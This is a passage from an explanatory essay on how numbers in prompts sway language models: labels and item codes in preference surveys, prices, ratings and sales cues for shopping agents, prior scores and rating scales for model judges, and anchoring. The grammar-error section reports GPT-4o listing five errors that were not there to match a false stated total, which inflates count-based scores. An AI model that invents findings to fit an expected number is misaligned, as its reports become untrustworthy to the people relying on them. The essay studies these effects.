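Most of these experiments use questions that a capable model can answer without relying on the labels. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* varied how similar the options were. In the easy version, a model matched a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird with one of four descriptions, and the wrong descriptions were of things like vehicles or food. In the hard version, the wrong descriptions were of similar blackbirds.

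LLaVA-v1.5-13B spread its answers fairly evenly across the labels in the easy version. In the hard version it chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was right, wherever "A" appeared in the list. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's choices depended on both label and position. With the labels in their usual order it mostly chose "C", and when the order was reversed it chose "D", which was then at the top. InternVL2.5-8B developed only a slight preference for "A". All three models are small and fairly old, but in each of them the bias grew as the options became harder to tell apart.

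Two identical kettles are the extreme case, so this evidence suggests that labels, positions and perhaps item codes should matter more there than in an ordinary test. But this may not hold. The models relied on labels because they couldn't find the right answer to a hard question, whereas a capable model can see that two descriptions are identical and that neither is the right answer. It might then say so, choose at random or always take the first, which would hide any effect of the number.

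### What preference surveys can rule out

Questions in surveys of models' preferences have no right answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They labelled the two descriptions "Option A" and "Option B" and told the model to reply with only the letter. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

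They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, a utility isn't a fixed number but varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, and the probability that outcome x beats outcome y is:

P(x beats y) = Φ[(μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50 percent and a difference of 2 into about 98 percent. Mazeika and colleagues reportedly found that GPT-4o ranked the outcomes in much the same way when labels such as 1 and 2 replaced A and B. This is good evidence that the labels didn't create the rankings, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect on GPT-4o's individual choices.

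Asking each question in both orders cancels out a preference for a label. Suppose a model has little preference between a parrot and a goldfish and always answers "1" when comparing them. Each animal wins when it is listed first, so the survey records a tie. With letters, the model might always answer "B", which also produces a tie. The ranking is then the same for both sets of labels, even though a label or a position decided every answer.

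An item code, by contrast, stays with its option when the order changes. If every outcome had a permanent code, such as "Scenario 112" or "Scenario 907", changing the order would not cancel a preference for higher codes, and that preference would become part of each outcome's utility. The ranking could still look stable, because most pairs of outcomes differ in utility by far more than a code could plausibly add.

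Suppose a high code adds 0.25 to an outcome's average utility, in units of the denominator in the formula above. If two outcomes were identical except for their codes, the model would choose the one with the high code 60 percent of the time, a number effect of 10 points. But if the high code went to an outcome that was already ahead by 2 units, the probability of the model choosing it would rise only from 97.7 to 98.8 percent.

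Suppose that the average utilities of the 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 in the same units, that half of the outcomes get high codes, and that a researcher repeats the survey with the codes reassigned at random. Apart from sampling error, the two sets of utilities would have a correlation of about 0.996. The codes wouldn't matter for choices between unlike outcomes, but the 10 points would still affect a person choosing between two nearly equal kettles. Most researchers would miss this because they would take the correlation as proof that the codes don't matter.

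A correlation over all the outcomes is therefore the wrong summary for this purpose. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* surveys which tasks GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 prefer. It shows each task's rating separately for two response formats, which is more informative because readers can see whether particular ratings change. Even this can miss a small effect on close pairs unless the survey contains enough of them.

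Consistent choices don't rule out an effect of the attached numbers either. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models almost never chose in circles, such as by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. They interpret this as evidence that models have value systems. But a model that always chose the option with the higher item code would never choose in circles, and a utility function would describe its choices perfectly. In the experiment by Blumer and colleagues, the most consistent answers came from the question about which number to put first, which a model can answer by sorting the numbers.

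A survey that already covers hundreds of outcomes could include the missing test with little extra work. The researcher would enter some outcomes twice with identical text, attach a different random code to each copy, and ask the model to choose between the copies in both orders. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect, where the model chooses the copy with the higher code 55 percent of the time, would take roughly 800 independent choices spread over many pairs of codes.

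## How do models weigh prices, ratings and review counts?

A kettle's price, star rating and number of reviews usually matter to a buyer, while its item code is probably unrelated to its quality. A model that responds to the first three may therefore be choosing sensibly. Its response is a bias if it is far larger than the difference between the numbers warrants, or if it persists after the model is told that the numbers are meaningless.

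It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a model responds too strongly to a rating. Suppose two kettles are identical except that one has 4.6 stars and the other 4.5. If customers' ratings have a standard deviation of one star and each kettle has 100 reviews, the average ratings of two equally good kettles would differ by at least 0.1 stars about half the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the 4.6-star kettle is better, but choosing it every time is still right, because weak evidence is enough to break a tie. The model gives the rating too much weight only if it gives up something more valuable for it, such as by paying $50 for that kettle when the other costs $30.

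### Choosing one of two products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before a shopping agent reads them. The agent had two products from the same category of a simulated shop open in separate tabs, and had to add the best product to its cart. In the unmatched condition, the products' ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and their prices by at most 50 percent. In some trials, one page also showed a sales message, such as "This product is a best seller!"

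Cherep and colleagues then ran the experiment on new pairs with equal ratings, and again on the same pairs after changing the prices to be equal too. In total, they tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. The table shows the effects for six of the models, in percentage points. An effect of 80 points means the product with the feature wins about 90 percent of the time and the other product 10 percent. That would be 40 points above chance on the scale used earlier for the number effect.

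| Chooser | Higher rating (unmatched) | Lower price (unmatched) | Lower price (ratings matched) | Originally lower price (both matched) | Viewed first (both matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | −14.5 | −15.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | −4.6 | −12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −9.0 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | −3.6 | −47.4 |
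| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −10.2 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Most models chose by rating when the ratings differed and by price when they didn't. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored both and nearly always chose the first product it viewed.

The condition with matched prices and ratings shows that the displayed price itself caused the preference for cheaper products. If the models had been responding to something else about those products, such as clearer descriptions, they should have kept choosing them after the prices became equal. None of the 17 models did so to a statistically significant degree. This doesn't show that the response to price was excessive. Taking the cheaper of two products with the same rating is sensible, so Llama 4 Maverick's 93 points could be good judgment.

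When the informative numbers were tied in the same condition, product order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the second product. Sales messages also moved most models' choices by 10 to 60 points.

It is unclear how the models compare with people. Thirty participants made 50 choices each. Viewing order shifted their choices by 4 points, rating by 5 and price by 9.4, but none of these effects was statistically significant. The sales messages had a significant effect of 9.9 points. People saw only the unmatched pairs, where the models' largest effects were 81 points for rating and 34 for price. Llama's 93-point effect comes from a condition that wasn't tested on people. The human averages also combine people with different tastes. If some shoppers look for bargains and others distrust low prices, the price effect largely cancels out, even though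 each of them cares about price. Repeated trials with one model don't average over different shoppers.

The human figures therefore don't show how much weight a rating deserves. The models may still give ratings too much weight, because customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, as Cherep and colleagues point out. The size of a difference also seemed to matter little. In a further test with a wider range of prices, once one product was clearly cheaper, a larger gap made the models only slightly more likely to choose it. That would be reasonable if the products were otherwise equal, but they differed in other ways too, and a large saving should outweigh more of those differences than a small one.

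Six of the models also received a description of the user. When it said that the user "doesn't put much stock in what other customers think", the models relied less on ratings and more on price. So the models can discount ratings to suit a user's taste, but Cherep and colleagues never told a model that the ratings themselves were meaningless.

### Weights from a randomised page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured what shopping agents give up for a better rating. Their simulated shop, ACES, displays eight products in two rows of four, and the agent picks one from a screenshot. They used eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 random pages for each.

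Every page shuffled the products and changed their numbers. About two thirds of the prices ended up between 74 and 135 percent of the original. A product with 4.5 stars could get anything from 4.1 to 4.9, and review counts often doubled or halved. The pages also assigned badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Allouah and colleagues then fitted a formula that gives each product a score:

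Score = product constant + position + badges + (price weight × ln price) + (rating weight × stars) + (review weight × ln reviews)

Probability of choosing a product = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all eight products

The product constant absorbs whatever makes a particular toothpaste attractive apart from the numbers. These are the main weights:

| Weight | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
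|---|---|---|---|
| Price (ln) | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| Rating (per star) | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Reviews (ln) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Top row instead of bottom | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

If GPT-4.1 chooses a kettle 10 percent of the time, raising the kettle's rating by 0.1 stars roughly doubles that probability. The weight on ratings is 8.30, so the kettle's score rises by 0.1 × 8.30 = 0.83, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^0.83, or 2.29. The odds rise from 0.111 (10 to 90) to 0.255, which is a probability of 20.3 percent. Doubling the number of reviews instead would raise the probability from 10 percent to about 15.6 percent, and doubling the price would lower it to about 3.5 percent.

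The weights also show how much more a seller could charge for an improved product without losing sales. The price increase has to cancel the gain in score:

Price multiplier = e^(gain in score / size of the price weight)

For GPT-4.1 and a tenth of a star, this is e^(0.83 / 1.61), or 1.67. The model is as likely to buy a kettle with 4.6 stars for $50 as the same kettle with 4.5 stars for $30. The extra $20 is hard to defend if each rating is based on 100 reviews, though the gap would be much stronger evidence with 10,000. The formula can't be used to tell whether the models take this into account, because it gives a tenth of a star the same weight however many reviews support it. It also applies the same percentage to toothpaste, where 67 percent is a few dollars, and to washing machines, where it is hundreds.

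The models' responses to price look more ordinary. The price weights imply that a 1 percent price increase reduces sales of a product with a small market share by about 1.6 to 2.2 percent, which Allouah and colleagues consider broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. This fits poorly with the idea that models give too much weight to every number on the page.

### How instructions change the weights

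In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two added instructions. One told the model not to be influenced by a product's position. The other kept that sentence and added "The user is price sensitive." Applying the multiplier formula to the new weights gives these price increases:

| Improvement | Model | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
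|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 39% | 4% |
| 0.1 more stars | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 68% | 5% |
| 0.1 more stars | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 34% | 2% |
| Top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| Top row | GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Top row | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

Adding one short sentence about the user cut the value the models placed on a tenth of a star by roughly 90 percent or more. The original weights therefore depend partly on a guess about an unknown shopper, which changes readily with new information. The 64 percent is not a fixed measure of how much weight GPT-4.1 gives to ratings.

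The position results are stronger evidence of bias. The experimenters shuffled the products, so the top row carried no information, although a model could reasonably have assumed that a shop puts its best products first. That assumption is harder to justify when the prompt includes an instruction to ignore position, but even then, a place in the top row made up for an 80 percent higher price with Claude Sonnet 4. The preference also appeared when the models received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. However, it can change between versions of a model. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row and its replacement favoured the top, so we can't assume that any of these weights hold for current models.

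### The price at which a cue stops working

ACES derives its price equivalents from a formula. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured price equivalents directly. They showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating, review count and specifications, and added a sentence (a "cue") to one of them. They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent above the other's. The price equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue only half the time. The researchers counterbalanced the cue and the position, and the main data set has 113,472 trials with seven models.

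When the prices were equal, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." It also nearly always chose headphones with a neutral factual sentence over headphones with no added sentence. The sales claim had the stronger effect, because it decided the choice until the headphones cost about 13 percent more ($17 on a $130 product), compared with 2 percent more for the neutral sentence. Counting choices at equal prices would not have revealed this difference.

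The price equivalent was 1.3 percent with "over 1,000 customers" and 21.4 percent with "over 100,000". The two larger customer counts tested came with the word "best-selling", so these figures don't isolate the effect of the count. Such a claim may also be real evidence of quality. GPT-4o responded to relevance too, with "recommended by audio experts" worth 19.8 percent on headphones but only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine.

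Cues that restate the same fact are a cleaner test, because they should not change what a model will pay. GPT-4o would pay 22 percent more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for headphones that "1 out of 10 buyers returns". This is a framing bias, but it could come from the word "returns" as easily as from the smaller number. Restating a rating on a different scale, which changes only the digits, added no premium for headphones and 0.2 percent for coffee machines.

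A high price equivalent can also mean that a model barely responds to price. In trials without a cue, GPT-4o chose the more expensive of two identical products 1 percent of the time when it cost 10 percent more. Amazon's small model Nova Micro did so 44 percent of the time, and it kept choosing products with the strongest sales claims at more than twice the price. The price equivalents from ACES have the same weakness, because they are also calculated by dividing by the response to price. The figures are rough even for GPT-4o. Estimates of its price equivalent for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10 percent to more than 26 percent across just six pairs of headphones.

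### What a model would pay for a better hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred willingness to pay from 240 choices between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in features such as the view, the floor, access to a club and the cancellation terms, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The method again divides a feature's weight by the weight of price. If a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's score and each extra HK$1,000 subtracts 2, the view is worth HK$250.

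The models' choices put a higher value on club access than people did, but a lower value on a harbour view. GPT-4o's choices implied HK$1,349 for club access and Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied HK$849, compared with HK$437 in an earlier survey of people by Masiero and colleagues. For a harbour view, the figures were HK$116 and HK$264, compared with HK$771 for people. The description of the club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and removing those words cut the value for Llama 3.3 70B from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Reusens and colleagues take this as a sign that longer descriptions can manipulate models, but some of the drop is reasonable because breakfast and cocktails are worth money.

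Reusens and colleagues also list the cases in which the inference breaks down:

- Some small models chose the first room whatever its features, so their choices revealed nothing about price.
- When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room. The choices then contained no trade-off from which to calculate a value. GPT-4o and Llama did the same in over 95 percent of cases, and the few remaining choices produced absurd results, such as a negative value for a better view.
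- When the user was a business traveller with a generous employer and a history of choosing expensive rooms, Gemini's price weight became positive. Taken literally, it preferred to pay more.

Very large values may be unreliable even when the price weight has the right sign. The method divides by the price weight, so a weight close to zero produces a very large value. With the business traveller but no history, Gemini's value for club access was HK$92,562. No two rooms in the experiment differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so any value above that is an extrapolation, including Llama's HK$1,874.

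### When a price changes more than the price

Reusens and colleagues suggest that Gemini preferred expensive rooms because it equated a higher price with more comfort. If so, raising the price changed both the cost of the room and the quality that the model assumed. This confounding can affect every study of prices described here.

If an experimenter asks in separate conversations whether a customer would buy a kettle for $30 or for $90, the model may assume a wealthier customer, a more expensive shop and a sturdier kettle at the higher price. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which varying the price between prompts changed what models assumed about unstated characteristics and competitors' prices. Their own design reduces this problem by showing both products together and holding one price fixed, so the customer and the shop are the same for both. They acknowledge that a model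 can still treat the higher price as a sign of quality.

Randomising the prices doesn't solve this either. In ACES the price multipliers were unrelated to the products' real quality, but the models could still infer quality from price. GPT-4.1's price weight of −1.6 might combine a weight of −3 for the money with +1.4 for the inferred quality. A seller could still charge 67 percent more for an extra tenth of a star. But if the model treated price as unrelated to quality, that figure would fall to 32 percent, since e^(0.83 / 3) is about 1.32. When a model infers quality from price, the measured trade-off can therefore overstate how much it values a rating.

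A model can make such inferences even when the products are identical. In another test, Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings that were the same except that one was 1 percent cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one in 9 percent of trials and the older GPT-4o in 26 percent, which the researchers count as errors. Some models wrote that the lower price could be a pricing error or an outdated listing. Those explanations may not be the real cause of the choices, and other models missed the difference. But an unexplained discount on one of eight identical products is a little odd, and avoiding it isn't necessarily irrational.

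An experimenter could remove the ambiguity by stating that both kettles are the same model from the same factory and that a program drew their prices, ratings and review counts at random. Price should still affect the choice, because the cheaper kettle saves money even when its price is random, but ratings and review counts should have no effect. None of these four studies included such a statement, although Jhang used a similar one for anchors in estimation questions.

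## Do scores shown to a model judge change its verdict?

Most model judges give a text a lower score when the prompt says that an earlier version did badly. The main experiment on this doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the number itself.

An earlier score can reach a judge in several ways. In many systems, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the writer revises it if the score is below a threshold. The software may then show the judge the attempt number and the last score along with the revision. In other systems, a classifier labels a message, and a second model sees the label when it reviews the message. A judge that works through several rounds in one conversation also has its own last rating in the prompt.

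It can be reasonable for a judge to use the earlier score. A draft that earned 2 out of 5 probably had real faults, and the revision may not have fixed them all. But developers usually treat the second score as independent of the first. Suppose the first judge gives a text 2, and the second would give it 4 on its own but gives it 3 after seeing the 2. A developer who averages the two scores gets 2.5 instead of 3, and the first judge's score has three quarters of the weight in that average instead of half.

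### Eight judges and a low earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as judges on 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Each task had one fixed answer, which another model wrote to be competent but not exceptional. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

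The experiment had three conditions. The prompt in the first contained only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which a program drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The range stopped at 3.99 because accepted texts don't come back for revision. The experiment used four temperatures and made 100 calls for each combination of model, task, condition and temperature. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 gave a usable score.

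The table compares the third condition with the first. The intervals come from resampling the tasks, because 100 calls about the same text provide little evidence about other texts.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
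| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the drops for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B were tiny, with intervals that only just exclude zero. The average drop was smallest in code review, at 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 points in the other three task types. If every text lost 0.4 points, their ranking would not change, but a rule that accepts texts at 4.0 would reject many that would otherwise pass.

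### What the third condition leaves open

The third condition added a score and an attempt number and changed the layout of the note, so the difference between the second and third conditions isn't the effect of the score alone. The judges also weren't told that the scores were random, so a prior score of 1.3 looked like a real verdict on an earlier draft.

Isolating the effect of the prior score would require keeping the rest of the note the same. Some prompts could contain "Attempt 2, prior score 2.7" and others "Attempt 2, queue number 2.7". If only the prior score lowers the judge's score, the cause is what the number means. If both notes lower it, any number in that place is enough. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves name a matched note with an irrelevant number as the missing control. Testing high prior scores would also help distinguish anchoring from a penalty for resubmission.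 A prior score of 4.9 should raise the new score if it acts as an anchor, while a judge that marks down resubmitted work would still give a lower score.

The researchers also tested whether the size of the prior score matters, using one creative-writing task chosen because the effect there was strong. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with the full note. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7 to 100 percent, with little difference between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. The paper describes this as a threshold-like pattern, in which any low score causes about the same drop. But the measure covers only the digit before the decimal point. If every score began with a 4 and the average was 4.36, GPT-4.1 was also using decimals, which could still have varied with the prior score.

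Prior scores apparently did change GPT-4.1's verdicts on a summarization task. Each extra point of prior score was associated with 0.27 more points from the model, an anchoring index of about 0.27. The main experiment drew its prior scores at random, so comparing the verdicts that followed low and high scores would show which of the two tasks is typical. However, the paper reports such comparisons only for a few selected cases.

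Two remedies were tested on the same summarization task. Without either, the full note lowered the score GPT-4.1 gave by 0.43 points. Asking it to analyse each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Telling it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes left the drop at 0.46, although the size of the prior score no longer made a difference. GPT-4.1 may therefore have reacted both to the number and to being told that the text had been resubmitted, with the warning removing only the reaction to the number. The warning also raised the scores given without any history, from 4.25 to 4.50, so the rise in scores given with the note, from 3.82 to 4.04, does not on its own show that the warning worked.

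### When the earlier verdict is a label

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested this with labels, using 441 business messages that people had sorted into three classes, one of them for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of these when shown no label and 11 percent when shown the classifier's wrong label. The researchers attached a random wrong label to each of the other 219 messages, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on them from 76 to 68 percent. Here the warning did remove the label's effect, and accuracy was 74 percent with or without the wrong label.

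All the labels in these tests were wrong, so deferring to them could only do harm. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li and colleagues added right or wrong conclusions to questions about images. When the conclusion supposedly came from a tool, a right one led Qwen3.5-4B to correct 92 percent of its errors, and a wrong one led it to replace 77 percent of its correct answers with wrong ones. For the small model d1-3B, the figures were 28 and 10 percent. Qwen3.5-4B answers about 73 percent of the original questions correctly, so by its figures the tool would have to be right roughly 70 percent of the time before showing its conclusions did more good than harm, whereas the classifier in the business example was right half the time.

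### Telling a model how many errors to find

A number in the prompt can also change what a model reports finding in a text. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays by learners of English and asked for a list of the grammatical errors. A human annotator had marked between three and seven errors in each passage. The prompt gave either no error count, the annotator's count, or a count that was two higher or two lower. The table shows how far the models' average count was from the annotator's.

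| Model | No number | True number | Two too many | Two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The two false numbers differ by four, and changing from one to the other moved the GPT and Claude models' error counts by 3.3 to 3.7, which gives an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. The Gemini models' counts barely moved. But those models also missed more than two errors per passage with every prompt, so Yang can't tell whether they resist anchoring or just tend to report few errors.

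A model may have to invent errors to reach a false total. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. Told that there were six, it listed that one again and added five that weren't there, such as spaces before punctuation marks. But the prompt had said that the text contained "exactly" six errors and asked for all of them, so part of this is following instructions. Yang doesn't claim to separate that from anchoring. Presenting the six as the output of a random-number generator would separate them.

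The effect on evaluations doesn't depend on the explanation. Some evaluations check only whether the number of reported errors is right, using a score that works out as:

Count score = 2 × smaller of the two counts / (reported count + true count)

A model that lists four imaginary errors in a passage with four real ones gets a perfect count score of 1. Telling GPT-5.4 the true number of errors raised its average count score from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for overlap with the annotator's errors stayed at 0.20. In a second test, on 83 passages, models also had to write out the corrected text. Telling them the true number raised their count scores by 0.22 on average but the quality of their corrections by only 0.04.

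The stated number sometimes helped models find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overlap score rose from 0.28 to 0.51 when it was given the true number of errors, and to 0.56 when the stated number was two too low. The low number raised this score in all six models. The score penalises false alarms more than missed errors, so a shorter list probably helps a model that keeps only its most confident findings. A false number can therefore raise the overlap score while lowering the count score.

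Some prompts already reveal how many errors to expect. Yang cites a 2024 competition on errors in clinical notes, where each note contained one error or none and the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline included this information.

### Scored examples as a remedy

Developers sometimes show a judge a score on purpose, to correct for differences in how strict judges are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared two models that agreed equally well with people about which essays were better, but whose scores for the same essays were up to 219 points apart out of 1,000. Correcting a judge's scores with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that this kind of correction can remove. A cheaper option is to use the pull of a number deliberately, by showing the judge one text with its score as an example of what a 3 or an 8 looks like.

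Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether showing a judge a scored example changes its verdict. They used 1,753 questions with four responses each, only one of them correct. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 10, and its verdict counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three. Before scoring, the judge saw a response to a different question, along with the score out of 10 that GPT-5.4 had given that response earlier. The example was a good response, a bad one, one of each, or a response from an unrelated category.

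| Example shown | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Unrelated category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.1 points higher with each kind of example than without one. Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. Without an example, a fifth of the questions ended in a tie, which counted as an error, so a slight change in how the judge spreads its scores could also produce gains of this size. Averaging eight calls improved accuracy far more, and the examples then added nothing. The unrelated example did as well as the good one from the same category, which Lail and Markham take as a sign that the benefit comes from the scale rather than the subject.

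However, accuracy is a poor test of whether an example helps the judge use the scale consistently. The judge saw the same example before all four responses to a question. If the example was a bad response scored 2 out of 10, and it lowered every score by a point, the order of the four responses and the accuracy would stay the same. The shift would matter when a developer compares scores across questions or accepts every response above a fixed score.

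Some evidence suggests that scores shown to a model judge change its verdict. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that, in an evaluation of a financial adviser, adding one example of a 4-point response changed the scores of unrelated responses. In their experiment, five judges scored responses from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer marked 5. Adding the reference answer changed 35 to 49 percent of the scores. It also showed the judges what a good answer to that question contains, so many of the changes may have been improvements. Showing the same answer without the 5 would isolate the number's effect.

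### Changing the scale

A rating scale puts numbers in front of a judge even when the prompt contains no earlier score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100:

Converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the scale made no difference, each column of this table would contain one number.

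| Scale | Competition mathematics | Open-ended requests | Explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 70.7 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 69.7 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 50 | 71.3 | 94.8 | 82.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| 3 to 15 | 68.3 | 94.3 | 81.4 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 65.7 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

Changing the range from 0–5 to 0–50 changed the averages by less than 3 points. Individual scores changed more, and on the test of explicit instructions, 21 percent of them moved by more than 10 points.

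The unusual scales distorted scores the most because the model tends to pick familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58 percent of cases, which converts to 80 out of 100, whereas on the 0–5 scale it gave the maximum in 79 percent. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused little distortion because the familiar 2.0 is close to the maximum. The prompt never displayed the 7.0, so this isn't anchoring in the strict sense. Telling the judge that an excellent answer earns the maximum nearly solved the problem for mathematics with known answers, where the share of scores more than 10 points off fell from 65 to 3 percent. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97 to 72 percent.

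Li and colleagues replaced a 1–5 scale for judging images with 0–4, 6–10, 10–50 and −2 to 2. Grades shifted by 5 percent of the scale on average across their 13 models. The small model LFM2.5-VL-3B did worst on the scale with negative numbers. Its grades moved by 1.4 steps on average, and their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.71 to 0.12. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that model grades agreed most closely with human grades on a 0–5 scale and least closely on 0–10.

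Some of these differences would appear even if nobody changed the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, asked seven judges to score the same texts twice with identical prompts, and GPT-5-mini gave a different score to between 17 and 36 percent of them, depending on the test. The 21 percent above may therefore be largely noise. The researchers then reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and subtracted this noise:

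Effect of reversal = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

Correcting for inconsistency on identical prompts makes a considerable difference. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 both gave matching verdicts on the normal and reversed scales about 81 percent of the time. But on identical prompts, Gemma's verdicts matched 98 percent of the time and GPT-5.4's only 86 percent, so reversing the scale lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and 4 points for GPT-5.4.

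Reversing the scale so that 1 was the best mark reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and test. The digits themselves evidently affect these judges' verdicts, not just the descriptions beside them. The judges may tend to pick higher digits, or they may sometimes score as if the highest digit were still the best. The first tendency would make reversed verdicts harsher on every text, while the second would make them harsher on good texts and more lenient on bad ones.

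## Why do irrelevant numbers affect models?

Suppose a model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then overestimates a pelican's weight. Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different results on other questions.

The model may be repeating results it has read. Its training text probably contains many accounts of the wheel-of-fortune experiment, including the answers people gave. If so, the effect should be strongest on famous questions and when the prompt names the experiment, and a number from a slot machine should hardly affect the model's answer to an unfamiliar question about a pelican.

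Another possibility is copying, in which any number in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer with that number or one near it. A random number should then shift the estimate about as much as an informative one. But if the model treats the number as a hint, as people sometimes do, a figure from a reference book should shift the estimate and a number from a slot machine should not.

The last explanation is uncertainty. A model without a firm answer spreads its probability over many candidates, so a weak influence can change which one it gives. Uncertainty predicts when a number will matter but doesn't explain why the answer moves toward the number, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations.

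### Repeating a famous result

*Anchors in the Machine* tested six small open models on the famous question about African countries in the United Nations and on ten altered versions of it. The altered versions asked about Asian, South American, English-speaking, EU and French-speaking countries. Each group appeared once with the original anchors of 10 and 65 and once with another pair 55 points apart, such as 30 and 85. The table shows how many percentage points higher the expected answer was after the high anchor than after the low one.

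| Model | Famous question | Altered versions, average | Altered versions, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 |
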